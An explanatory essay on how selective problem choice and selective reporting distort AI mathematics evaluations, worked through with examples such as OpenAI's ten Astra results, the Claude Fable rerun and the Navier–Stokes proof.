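# Selection and publication effects in AI evaluation sets built from solved problems

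## How choosing problems and results changes a measured score

Selection effects and publication effects can make a test misstate what an AI model can do, even when the grading is correct. A selection effect is a distortion of the score caused by how problems got into the test. A publication effect arises when people report some results and leave out others. Both matter more now that AI models settle open research questions, because people cite those successes as evidence of the models' capability and turn the solved questions into new tests.

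An evaluation set is the collection of problems used to score a model. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) adopts an earlier definition of a benchmark as an evaluation set together with a scoring rule. A user wants to know how often the model will succeed on problems she hasn't given it yet. A forecaster wants the success rate over a whole class of problems, such as open conjectures in number theory, and perhaps the size of one company's lead over another. The score estimates these quantities well only if the problems in the set resemble the ones the user or forecaster cares about.

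In mathematics, it is usually easier to confirm that a published success is correct than to find out how many failures accompanied it. Many results now come as proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

### From open problem to test item

Erdős Problem 152 is one of the many questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős that Thomas Bloom collects on a website. A proving agent from Google DeepMind solved it, and a Lean proof has been public since April 2026. By October, *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) had included it in a benchmark of 200 research problems, 110 of them resolved during 2026 and 90 still open. People make choices at every step between posing a problem and putting it in a benchmark, and each choice can change the measured score.

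Solved problems, meaning those whose solutions were known before the test in question, tend to be ones that current methods can reach, so they are not a random sample of all problems. Those methods now include AI. Yao and colleagues found that the solution materials for 55 of the 110 resolved problems credit an AI system with the key mathematics, and OpenAI's models account for 46 of those 55. A pool like this partly reflects what one company's models are good at.

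A curator then decides which problems to include. Yao and colleagues started from 291 leads on solved problems and ended with 110. For their experiments they used 40 of these plus 10 open problems, and they included a solved problem only if a computer had rechecked its solution. This requirement is sensible, but it favours problems that are easy to state and prove formally.

*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026), a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, tests models on 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. The list came from an earlier project, whose researchers had prompted Google's Gemini model to pick 500 conjectures out of 2,649. They asked for conjectures that were not trivial, not famous, and "good candidates for automated theorem-proving". The last condition probably raises every model's score.

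The developer picks which problems to try, how many attempts to allow and when to stop. Much of this happens during development-time evaluation, the often repeated and private testing done before a model's release. The stopping point alone can change the score substantially. When Yao and colleagues let each session end as soon as the agent gave up, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol solved 2 of the 40 resolved problems. When their software kept resuming the session until three hours had passed, the model solved 7.

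Results are selected again when someone decides what to publish. In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, at a stated cost of under $2,000 each. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) remarked that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them. Whole models can also go unreleased. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025), a statistical study of how design decisions affect language models, cautions that people are more likely to release a new model when it does well, and therefore checks its own estimates for publication bias.

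Finally, other researchers reuse the solved problem as a test. Yao and colleagues, for example, ran seven AI agents on Problem 152. The agents failed all 28 attempts made with either no search tool or one frozen at early January 2026, before any of the solutions had appeared. With the live web, they succeeded in 11 of 14 attempts, each time after fetching the problem's page or its forum thread, which links to the proof. Across the 40 resolved problems, the best agent solved 7 without any search and 27 with the live web, and 167 of the 181 live-web successes came from attempts that had fetched a known solution.

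Reusing solved problems also makes models harder to rank. An OpenAI model does not count as rediscovering what an earlier OpenAI model discovered, so Yao and colleagues also give a count for each model that excludes problems solved by its own lineage or before its training data ended. That leaves 15 problems for GPT-6.1-sol, which solved 4, and 30 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, which solved 3. Each count is fair to its own model, but the two cover different sets of problems, so comparing 27% with 10% reintroduces a selection effect.

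### Existence claims and rate claims

How much harm these choices do depends on the conclusion being drawn. An existence claim means that a model can do something at least once, while a rate claim is about how often it succeeds on a stated kind of problem.

One success is enough to support an existence claim, such as the claim that a model can prove a long-open conjecture, no matter how many failures the developer discarded. A rate claim requires the attempted set, meaning every problem the developer tried the model on, including those it failed and those that went unreported. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* makes the same distinction, describing the autonomous results up to July 2026 as an "existence proof" and offering a fixed list of open problems as something of a "denominator".

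In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue that an existence claim, even one based on a single demonstration, can give governments and firms early warning, because a capability that appears only under favourable conditions may soon become widespread. They also caution that a one-off success may show that something is feasible but reveal little about a typical attempt, and that a handful of such runs cannot be used to rank models, because the variation between runs can exceed the difference between agents.

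In *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of agents on real AI research tasks, the agent improved on the baseline it was given in 1 of 15 complete runs. The agent can therefore beat the baseline, but it fails to do so 93% of the time. The first fact matters to someone worried about the capability, and the second to someone planning to rely on the agent.

In *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro* (2026), an agent correctly disproved a well-known conjecture about sums and products of numbers in 7 of 8 independent trials. That 87.5% measures how reliably the agent can disprove this one conjecture. Because all eight trials used the same problem, the rate doesn't show what share of other conjectures the agent could settle.

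OEIS Open comes much closer to what a forecaster needs. Adamczewski ran three models once each on all 492 conjectures, with a spending cap of $50 per conjecture. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, resolved 147, or 30%. Even this rate applies only to one list at one budget. With a $200 cap, the best model resolved 44% of a random sample of 100 of the conjectures. Adamczewski criticizes earlier announcements of AI mathematics for not disclosing the problems attempted, so nobody can calculate a success rate or an average cost. The announcements also leave unclear how much human mathematicians steered the search.

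An existence claim can also fail because the model copied the answer, a person supplied the key idea, or the success was a lucky guess. Random guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right on average, so Yao and colleagues count only checked proofs. A checked proof rules out that kind of luck, so the number of discarded attempts cannot weaken the claim.

### A selection effect in numbers

Take 100 problems, of which people have solved 40. A model succeeds on 50% of those 40 and on 2% of the other 60. A curator who builds a test from the solved problems will report a score of 50%. Over all 100 problems the rate is

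(40 × 0.50 + 60 × 0.02) / 100 = (20 + 1.2) / 100 = 21.2%.

Every answer in this example is graded correctly and the model has never seen any of the solutions, so the gap of 28.8 percentage points comes entirely from the 60 missing problems. The gap equals the share of problems left out (0.6) times the difference in the model's success rate between the included and missing problems (0.48). The effect is therefore small if the curator left out few problems, or if the missing ones are no harder for the model than the rest.

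The second of those quantities used to be nearly impossible to measure, since an unsolved problem has no reference answer to grade against. Lean has changed that for problems that can be stated formally, because it can check a proof of an open conjecture without a reference answer.

The 50% figure is still appropriate for some purposes, because 21.2% would badly mislead a user who brings only the kinds of problems that people already solve.

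The same arithmetic can make a model look weaker than it is. The model would score 2% on a test built only from the 60 unsolved problems. For an Epoch AI benchmark, Bloom picked the Erdős problems that seemed hardest and most interesting among those still open in August 2026. This excluded any problem that AI had already solved, so a model could score low on the benchmark and still have a much better record on Erdős problems as a whole.

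*Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, was filtered even more directly. Contributors' questions reached human review only if several leading models had failed them, and about 13,000 questions got through after more than 70,000 logged attempts. On the finished exam, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) describes the low scores as "partially by design".

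Selecting problems can also make one model look better than another that is equally capable. Wohnig and colleagues imagine two models, A and B, that each solve half of all problems of some kind. On a test built from the problems that A solves and B fails, A scores 100% and B scores zero. They similarly argue that *Humanity's Last Exam* puts the models used to filter its questions at a disadvantage compared with new models. The effect seems to run in that direction, but its size depends on how much a new model's failures overlap with those of the older models. If they overlap almost completely, the new model's advantage is slight.

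### A publication effect in numbers

Now suppose the set of problems is fine and the reporting is not. A developer tries a model on *n* problems and the model solves *k* of them. The developer publishes every success, and publishes each failure with probability *f*. On average the public sees *k* successes and *f*(*n* − *k*) failures, so the visible success rate is about

*k* / (*k* + *f*(*n* − *k*)).

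Suppose 20 of 1,000 attempted problems are solved, a true success rate of 2%. If every success is published but only one in a hundred failures is, the success rate among published results is 20 / (20 + 9.8), or about 67%.

| Chance that a failure is published | Visible rate if the model solves 20 of 1,000 | Visible rate if it solves 200 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 33% |
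| 0.1 | 17% | 71% |
| 0.01 | 67% | 96% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

The table shows that visible success rates can mislead anyone comparing models. Two developers may have equally good models, each with a true rate of 2%. If one publishes a tenth of its failures and the other a hundredth, their visible rates are 17% and 67%, so the developer that discloses more looks far worse. Heavy filtering also hides progress. When a developer publishes only a hundredth of its failures, a tenfold improvement in the true rate, from 2% to 20%, appears as a rise from 67% to 96%. In the bottom row, the visible rate is useless and readers can only count successes, so they can't tell whether ten published proofs came from twelve attempted problems or twelve thousand.

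Other sciences have long had this problem. *Dead Science Walking* (2026), a paper on publication bias and automated research, describes the evidence for a "file drawer" of unpublished negative results and notes that trial registries and preregistration arose partly in response. Both require researchers to record a study before its results are known.

The 2% in the example is plausible. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) warned of a strong bias against reporting negative results when people try AI tools on open problems, since a failed attempt brings little reward and rarely spreads on social media. He pointed to a public log, kept by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven, that records failures as well as successes. Based on that log, the true success rate on the Erdős problems was about 1 or 2%. That figure describes the models of early 2026 and has dated more than Tao's other observation,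 that with more than 600 problems open, even a rate that low yields an impressive list of solutions.

### Contamination and benchmark overfitting

Two other distortions often turn up alongside these and are easy to confuse with them. Contamination is the presence of test problems, or their solutions, in what a model was trained on or can look up. For example:

A model's training data includes a published proof of a conjecture. When asked to prove that conjecture in a test, the model reproduces the published proof.

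Benchmark overfitting means gains on a particular evaluation set that do not carry over to new problems of the same kind:

When a developer scores fifty versions of a model on the same 200 questions and keeps the highest-scoring one, part of that version's lead is luck on those questions, and that part disappears on 200 new ones.

In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues studied this kind of test reuse across more than a hundred public competitions. It can happen without any solutions leaking, because developers can base their choices on the scores alone.

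Neither distortion affects the worked examples above. Removing every published solution from the model's training data would not change the 50% in the selection example, but adding the 60 missing problems would change it.

The usual defence is a holdout, a batch of problems that developers never see, so that a score on it can check the public one. *Humanity's Last Exam* keeps one to look for overfitting. Against contamination a holdout does less than one might hope. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, sort contamination into five types and argue that holding problems back closes only one of them, the direct leak of the test item. A private medical test written from published case reports is still exposed, because the reports themselves are in the training data. So is any test on which the agent can find the answers during the run, as happened with Problem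 152. (One of their five types, in which a model has learned the template of a question and fails when the names and numbers change, would count as overfitting under the definition used here.)

Fixing one problem with a score can also create another. Adamczewski expects that proofs of the resolved OEIS conjectures may enter the training data of later models, and proposes dropping every conjecture resolved before a model's training cutoff and comparing models on the rest. This removes the leaked proofs but leaves the conjectures that earlier models could not settle. Each new generation would therefore face a harder list, and would score lower than the last even if it were equally capable.

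## OpenAI's ten mathematical results of August 2026

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published results on ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. An unreleased model called Astra had found all ten. OpenAI wrote in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that it evaluates its models on open research problems "during development" and was sharing "a selection of ten results". In May it had announced a disproof of a conjecture by Erdős about distances between points, which was also found while it was evaluating an unreleased model.

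The ten results are hard to use as a measurement for two reasons. OpenAI did the testing in private, so nobody outside the company saw the list of problems beforehand. The ten are also a selection from a larger pool of attempts, and perhaps of successes, whose size OpenAI did not report.

One of the ten results concerns sphere packing, the problem of finding how tightly equal balls can fill a space. Nobody knows the best arrangement in spaces with very many dimensions, so mathematicians prove upper limits on the density instead. Astra made the first improvement since 1978 to a major limit of this kind.

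Another result concerns groups, which are sets of mathematical objects with a rule for combining them, such as the symmetries of a crystal. A group is "sofic", roughly, if simpler, finite groups can approximate it well. Mathematicians had long wondered whether every group is sofic, and Astra constructed one that isn't.

The third result concerns how quickly two players' chance of winning every copy of a game shrinks as they play more copies at once. The players can't talk to each other but share entangled quantum particles, and even the best players sometimes lose a single copy. Henry Yuen, a computer scientist who spent years on the question, proved in 2016 that the chance falls at least polynomially. Astra proved that it falls exponentially, which is much faster.

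People at OpenAI then used the model to write up the arguments, which came to 249 pages, and the model translated each argument into Lean. The proofs are complete, since the files contain no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing step (Quartz, 2026).

OpenAI had also said that there had been no progress on the problems' main results for at least a decade. But according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, the sphere-packing proof depends on an argument that the mathematician Stephen Miller and a collaborator published in 2016, and the key step in the work on groups combined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019. OpenAI later changed its wording. The dispute was mainly about credit, but it also bears on how the problems came to be on the list. Other people had recently published important ingredients for solving at least two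 of them, which may not be true of an open problem picked at random.

### The $2,000 figure

OpenAI put a price on the discoveries. At the prices it charged for Sol, a model already on sale, it put the "total number of tokens" for finding the solutions at roughly $2,000. (Tokens are the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and developers charge by the token.)

Readers interpreted OpenAI's $2,000 cost figure in two ways. Willison took it to mean less than $2,000 per problem, or up to $20,000 for the set. Scientific American took it as the cost of all ten problems. OpenAI's wording supports the second reading, since it gives a "total" for "these problems". On that reading, the average is about $200 per solution.

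The $2,000 figure for finding the solutions probably excludes the write-up and the Lean translation, which OpenAI described as later steps. It also doesn't show what was spent on problems that Astra failed to solve. The computer scientist Ernest Davis thought it a safe bet that the figure left out these failures, according to an email that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, quoted in his newsletter post *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*. Davis added that he would be astonished if the staff who worked on the project had cost less than $20,000 in salaries, and that $200,000 or more wouldn't surprise him.

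The $200 figure is the average cost of a success, with failed attempts excluded. A mathematician deciding whether to spend money on her own open problem needs to know how much an attempt costs and how likely it is to work.

### How many problems did OpenAI try?

Soon after the announcement, Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said publicly that "we did try other major problems without success". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, quotes the statement in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Brown didn't say how many problems OpenAI had failed to solve, but they included at least some of the Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. He added that OpenAI hadn't spent much on each problem and could have used much more computation.

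Davis explained why the number of problems attempted matters. If OpenAI had drawn ten important conjectures at random and Astra had solved them all, that would be amazing, though he thought it very unlikely. If OpenAI had picked 50 conjectures that looked promising and Astra had solved ten, that would still be amazing, but much less so. If OpenAI had run Astra on the thousand or so open Erdős problems plus 10,000 others and it had solved only ten, the failures would be significant evidence of the model's limits. The success rates in these three cases are 100%, 20% and about 0.09%, and OpenAI's announcement is compatible with all of them. Even the 20% rate would come from problems chosen to suit the model, so it couldn't be used as the rate for open conjectures in general.

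The only specific figure in circulation for how many problems OpenAI tried is a rumour. Frank Calegari, a number theorist who blogs as Persiflage, published *Look at everything that OpenAI failed to prove!* on 2 August. Three weeks later, in *OpenAI, updated* (Persiflage, 2026), he passed on "word on the math streets of SF" that OpenAI had tried something like 500 problems to get its ten solutions. He said he didn't know how much of an insider his source was, or where the source had heard it. Allowing for his own possible confirmation bias, he thought the number was within the expected range.

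Ten days after that, theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted the rumour on Mastodon and concluded, "~2% success rate, then." The arithmetic is correct, but both numbers are uncertain. The 500 is hearsay at two removes or more. The 10 may be too low, because OpenAI called its results a selection. A reader of Calegari's blog had heard that the company was holding plenty of unreleased results and asked how those figured in, but Calegari said he didn't know. If Astra had solved 30 of 500 and OpenAI had published the ten best, the rate would be 6%.

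A writer at the newsletter Understanding AI made a guess that didn't rely on the rumour, putting the rate at no more than 1% to 5% of the conjectures tried, but said there was no great evidence for it. One clue was Thomas Bloom's list of his ten favourite Erdős problems. Nine were still open after the August announcement, and OpenAI had solved the tenth in May. Because the August results include three other Erdős problems, the writer thought OpenAI had probably tried all ten on the list. The estimate therefore relies partly on a reasonable guess about which problems OpenAI attempted.

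OpenAI did give a denominator for a different, larger release in October, when it reported results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or about 9% (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*). That rate can't be applied to the August results, because the model and the choice of problems may both have differed.

Even people who notice that the number of attempted problems is missing can easily slip back into treating the ten results as a success rate. Harvey (2026), in *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, wrote that "the missing number is the denominator" and asked for a test on a set of open problems fixed in advance, with every failure counted. In the next sentence, he considered what would follow if Astra "keeps this hit rate", although nobody outside OpenAI knew the rate.

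### The rerun with Claude Fable

Within about a day of the announcement, the debate shifted from how good Astra was to whether it was better than models already on sale. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, gave the ten problems to Claude Fable, a model his company had already released, and it solved five within 24 hours.

Alpöge described the setup briefly. Fable worked autonomously from a generic prompt, without internet access, and he took extra care to keep information about OpenAI's solutions from leaking in. The five were numbers 4 to 8, which in the order of OpenAI's announcement are:

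- Connes's rigidity conjecture, about when certain groups can be recovered from algebras built out of them
- lower limits on the size of arithmetic circuits that compute the permanent, a function of a table of numbers
- the quantum game problem
- the hardness of approximating the closest point in a lattice, which is a regular grid of points
- Ehrhart's conjecture, about the largest volume of a certain kind of convex shape

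The two models found essentially the same argument only on Ehrhart's conjecture. This, along with the precautions Alpöge took, makes copying an unlikely explanation for the other four. Alpöge had an interest in the outcome, since his employer competes with OpenAI. But his report is more complete than OpenAI's in one respect, because it covers a list that somebody else had fixed and readers can see that five problems remained.

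Further evidence about other models came with weaker controls. Ryan Fedasiuk, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that both Sol and Fable had proved the existence of non-sofic groups in their ordinary chat interfaces. If so, Fable had reached six of the ten results. However, these chats took place after OpenAI had published its solution, and Fedasiuk doesn't say whether the models could look it up. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen says he had tried GPT-5.5, an older OpenAI model, on the quantum game problem about a month earlier, and it hadn't made much progress. This is a small, informal control, and one expert's session with an older model is hard to compare with either company's run.

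Marcus took the Fable result as proof that the public had fallen for marketing, and wrote that OpenAI "didn't even have a control group". A control group here would be another model, such as Sol, working on the same problems with the same budget. Without one, a reader can't tell how much of the success came from Astra and how much from trying a strong model on many open problems. In *Two critical updates re*, Marcus suggested that the real advance might have been finding out which open problems can be solved by this kind of search, and that maybe many systems can solve them once someone has flagged them.

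The mathematician Elliot Glazer similarly suspected that Astra was not a step change beyond Sol, and that the ten results came from a "concerted elicitation effort". Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model, for instance by trying many prompts, allowing more attempts or choosing suitable tasks. Brown's remark about low spending on each problem is weak evidence against this, because a company can put a great deal of effort into covering hundreds of problems while spending little on any one of them.

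Mowshowitz accepted that Fable and Sol could have solved at least some of the problems "if we already knew where to look". He thought it would have been more responsible of OpenAI to run Sol as a control with a similar budget, but he gave OpenAI credit for going first. He compared the results to computer security, where Anthropic's Mythos model could search through code and find flaws without being told where they were. Weaker models could often find the same flaw when pointed to the exact piece of code. In his view Astra had a similar ability, because OpenAI could aim it at a variety of major open problems and it would solve some of them.

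The comparison only partly fits, because pointing a model at the right lines of code does much of the search for it, while giving Fable a conjecture that Astra has solved gives Fable no information about the proof, provided the prompt is generic. The list saved Alpöge from spending money on the problems that Astra had failed to solve. If the rumour of 500 problems were right and each attempt cost $200, the whole search would have cost $100,000, or $10,000 per solution. The true figure could well be higher, since a model can stop once it finds a proof but may use its whole budget when it doesn't. Either way, Anthropic could have paid for the same search with Fable, but nobody knows how many problems Fable would have solved. Mowshowitz himself concluded that outsiders didn't have enough information to decide whether Astra was a step change.

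### Why the ten problems can't rank the two models

Suppose two models try the same 500 problems. Each solves 10, and 5 of the solved problems are the same.

| | Second model solves it | Second model fails |
|---|---|---|
| **First model solves it** | 5 | 5 |
| **First model fails** | 5 | 485 |

Both models score 2%, so they are equally good by this measure. A paired comparison, the usual way to compare two models on the same problems, also gives a tie. It excludes the problems that both models or neither solved, since these can't separate the two, and leaves 5 that only the first model solved and 5 that only the second solved.

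If the first model's developer publishes the ten problems that model solved, and somebody runs the second model on them, the first model scores 10 out of 10 and the second scores 5 out of 10. If the second model's developer had published first, the scores would be reversed.

A list of the first model's successes contains only the top row of the table, so it leaves out every problem that only the second model solves. The second model can therefore tie the first on this list but can't beat it. Over the full 500 problems, the first model would lead 10 to 5 if there were no problems that only the second could solve, and the second would lead 50 to 10 if there were 45. The rerun would produce the same 5 out of 10 in both cases.

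This applies to Astra and Fable. Alpöge's result fills in the top row, but filling in the bottom row would require running Fable on every problem that Astra failed. The control group that Marcus asked for would have had the same weakness if OpenAI had run Sol only on the ten published problems, so it would need to cover all the attempted problems.

The top row does suggest a limit on Astra's lead, though. If Fable solves half of the problems Astra solves, and possibly some that Astra doesn't, then Astra's total can't be more than about twice Fable's. This assumes that the ten are typical of Astra's successes and that the two models had similar chances at each problem. The second assumption is doubtful, because neither company has said how many times its model tried each one. Still, Fable solved half of a list that was tilted in Astra's favour, which supports Marcus and Glazer against anyone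 who took the ten as evidence of a huge gap.

One possible fix is to pool the problems that either model solved. In the example above, the pool has 15 problems and each model solves 10 of them, so they tie again. But the pool is fair only to the models used to build it. A third model that also solves 10 of the 500 problems, 6 of them in the pool, would score 6 out of 15 and look worse than the other two, even though it solved as many problems. Benchmarks of recently solved problems have a milder form of this bias when one company's models supplied many of the solutions, as OpenAI's had in the collection by Yao and colleagues. Pooling also can't give a success rate, since both models would score 67% on the pool while each solves only 2% of the 500 problems.

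A fixed list of problems that were open for every model avoids this. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Bloom and co-authors, tested five AI models on the same 68 open problems with the same budget of $300 each. GPT-6 Astra, the version that OpenAI eventually released, solved two (3%), and the other four models solved none. This result favours Astra, but a lead of two problems is weak evidence of how large the difference is.

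### What the same model would solve on a second try

The analysis above leaves out that a model may find a proof on one run and miss it on the next. This variation creates another bias against whichever model is tested second. The cause is regression to the mean. Results selected for being unusually good tend to be more ordinary when repeated, because they were partly due to luck.

Take 500 problems again. Suppose the model has a 40% chance of solving each of 20 fairly accessible problems on any one run, and a chance of 1 in 240 on each of the other 480. On average a run solves

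20 × 0.4 + 480 × (1/240) = 8 + 2 = 10 problems.

To find how many of these the model would solve again, square each chance, because the model has to succeed twice:

20 × 0.4² + 480 × (1/240)² = 3.2 + 0.008 ≈ 3.2 problems.

So an identical rerun solves only about 32% of the problems that the first run solved, and the model would score roughly 3 out of 10 on a list made from its own first run. The model is just as capable in the second run, which also solves ten problems on average, but about seven of them are different.

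Under these assumptions, a rival that scored 5 out of 10 on the list would be doing better than the model that produced it. Fable's five should be compared with Astra's score on a second run with the same number of tries, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't include that score. Setting Fable's five against Astra's ten compares a fresh test with a result already selected for success.

How large this effect was for the real ten depends on chances that nobody has published. In general, the share of first-run successes that come back is the sum of the squared chances divided by the sum of the chances. Very different values are compatible with an average of ten solved problems:

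| Chance of success on one run | Average number solved | Share solved again on an identical rerun |
|---|---|---|
| 10 problems at 100%, 490 at zero | 10 | 100% |
| 12 problems at 75%, 488 at 1 in 488 | 10 | 68% |
| 20 problems at 40%, 480 at 1 in 240 | 10 | 32% |
| 500 problems at 2% | 10 | 2% |

The Fable rerun makes the last row very unlikely. If every problem had only a 2% chance for either model, Fable would have solved 0.2 of the ten on average with one try at each. It would have needed more than 30 tries per problem to expect five. The more natural explanation is that some of the ten were well within reach of current models, which is what Marcus, Glazer and Mowshowitz all suspected in their different ways. There is also the sum-product conjecture, which an agent built on an OpenAI model disproved in 7 of 8 trials. For some problems, at least, the chance on a single run is high. (That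 conjecture, too, became a test only after somebody had disproved it.)

The calculation assumes that the two runs are independent and use the same prompt and budget, that the model gets one try at each problem, and that the developer publishes every success. Any of these assumptions could be wrong. If a prompt happens to suit a problem, reusing it makes the second run more likely to succeed than the model's average over many prompts would suggest. If the developer publishes only the most impressive results, the list may include a larger share of hard problems that the model was lucky to solve, which would lower the rerun score further.

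The number of tries makes the biggest difference. If the model gets five tries at each of the ten problems in the retest instead of one, its chance of solving an accessible problem rises from 40% to 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%, and it solves about 7.4 of the ten instead of 3.2. Fable ran for 24 hours, while OpenAI reported a token cost, and the companies have not published enough to convert one into the other. Five out of ten might come from a model slightly weaker than Astra, an equally strong one, or a much weaker one that had many more tries.

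### What the successes do establish

None of this makes the ten proofs less valuable as mathematics. A Forbes writer answered the cherry-picking objection in a passage that a reader quoted on Slashdot's *OpenAI's Astra Solved Decades-Old Math Problems For $2,000* (2026): "Whether the ten were cherry-picked or not, the certificates still verify." The writer is right, because showing that Astra could settle long-open research problems requires only examples, and OpenAI provided ten proofs in fields ranging from geometry to quantum computing.

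A low success rate also wouldn't in itself be a bad result. A commenter on the same Slashdot article, who said he was a mathematician, guessed that he solved 5% or fewer of the problems he worked on. He and Astra worked on different problems, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a 2% rate on major open questions would be impressive. If a machine can check the proofs and each attempt costs little, a user can afford many failures.

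The claims that compare Astra with other models are weaker. Fable solved five of the problems, so Astra is not the only model that could have solved those. If Fedasiuk was right about non-sofic groups, that leaves four: sphere packing, the related bounds on error-correcting codes, and two results on Erdős's questions about graphs. Fable's failure to finish these within Alpöge's 24 hours doesn't show that it couldn't solve them.

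OpenAI later used the results to help sell Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* introduced the model as "the world’s most intelligent and aligned model" and mentioned that it had "already helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics". The proofs fully support the second claim, but the first would need evidence from problems chosen without regard to whether Astra had solved them.

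## OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and its run on 4,000 problems

On 28 August 2026, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that the company announces internal results only when they would change people's view of the pace of progress.

Announcing only results that would change expectations leaves a lopsided record, though it is a reasonable way to decide what the public urgently needs to hear. Results that match expectations stay private, including most failures, because few people expect a model to prove a famous conjecture. Once an announcement has shifted expectations, a second result of the same difficulty no longer qualifies, so each announcement tends to look more impressive than the last.

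This can happen even without any progress. Suppose a company gets one notable result a month, its models never improve, and luck alone decides how impressive each result is. The company announces a result only if it beats everything before it. The first month's result always qualifies, the second month's has a 1 in 2 chance, the third month's 1 in 3, and so on. The expected number of announcements in a year is

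1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/12 ≈ 3.1.

The public would see about three breakthroughs, each bigger than the last, from a company whose models weren't improving. OpenAI's models were improving in 2026, but announcements chosen this way can't show how fast.

The rule also makes it hard to interpret OpenAI's silence about a problem. The company's model may have failed on the problem, never tried it, or solved it without anyone there thinking the result newsworthy.

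### The Navier–Stokes proof

Eleven days later, OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems asks whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly in three dimensions can reach unlimited speed within a finite time. OpenAI's system proved that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, and translated the proof into Lean. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) gives a reason for publishing that closely matches Brown's rule: it was important "to inform the world about the pace of AI progress".

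OpenAI began training a new internal model on 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been resolved. The rumours and the new model's benchmark scores prompted them to run it on all the open Millennium problems and a few other important ones.

The official statement of the Navier–Stokes problem has four versions, two in which the fluid's motion always stays smooth and two in which it can break down. OpenAI gave the opposing versions to separate groups of agents. It also tried some "easier" problems, including a similar question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, the internal friction of a fluid. Nearly 100 agents settled that question in about 50 hours.

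OpenAI then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems, and gave them the Euler solution. Staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and passed them to the other groups as new prompts. About 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of roughly 10,000 agents working at once had the proof.

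Six Millennium problems were open when the run began, and OpenAI solved one. But 1 in 6 is a poor estimate of the model's success rate on such problems, because OpenAI moved agents off the other five once this one looked promising. That was a sensible way to get a proof, but it means the other five were closer to abandoned than failed. OpenAI also switched to a further-trained version of the model partway through, so the result combines the work of two versions.

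OpenAI's accounting was better than for the ten results in August. It reported about 300 billion output tokens across all the problems it attempted, of which about 130 billion went to Navier–Stokes, so more than half went to other problems. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which makes the Navier–Stokes share about $6.5 million. The internal model's costs may differ, but the estimate fits the "millions of dollars" that executives mentioned to reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

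### How a rumour guides the search

Knowing that somebody has solved a problem can be valuable even without any details of the solution. Suppose a company's model can solve 1 in 50 famous problems, given a large budget for each. If the company picks problems at random, it will need an average of 50 expensive attempts per proof. Now suppose it learns from a reliable source that somebody using similar tools has solved two of a particular six problems. If its own model can solve the same two, it needs only about three attempts per proof. Its success rate on the problems it tries rises from 2% to 33% without any improvement in the model.

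The rumour that reached OpenAI was wrong. It came from the work of Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who had rerun OpenAI's ten problems on Claude Fable. They had solved a version of the Euler problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid, but no Millennium problem. OpenAI learned this only after finishing its own proof. The rumour prompted the search, but the decision to concentrate on Navier–Stokes came from the agents' own success with Euler.

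Willison compared this with computer security. The computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy had pointed out that a rumour of a bug can now be enough for somebody to find it, because anyone who hears the rumour can send agents to look. Willison wondered whether news of an unpublished proof might now lead people to spend millions of dollars trying to publish a proof first. If so, companies will disproportionately attempt problems on which other people have just made progress, and their success rates will overstate how well their models do on open problems in general.

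### Buckmaster's questions about the Codex drafts

Buckmaster also raised the possibility that OpenAI's model had benefited from the mathematicians' unpublished work. He and Alpöge had spent almost a year on their project, using Claude and Codex, and had their breakthrough on 15 August. They had put all their drafts into Codex.

In a statement that Willison quotes, Buckmaster says he asked OpenAI when it had sent its first prompt. He got no direct answer for some time, but the two sides eventually agreed that OpenAI had sent it within the previous few days, after information about his work had reached the company. He also asked whether the model had been trained on the Codex sessions or had access to them. OpenAI told him the model "did not look up user data". He asked again about training and, he says, got no answer.

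In its published account, OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before that work was public, and that they accessed no specific user data to solve the problem. OpenAI considers it unlikely that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but "cannot rule out" the possibility. It also says that the proofs differ significantly and that its Euler result, unlike the pair's, concerns a fluid with no outside force.

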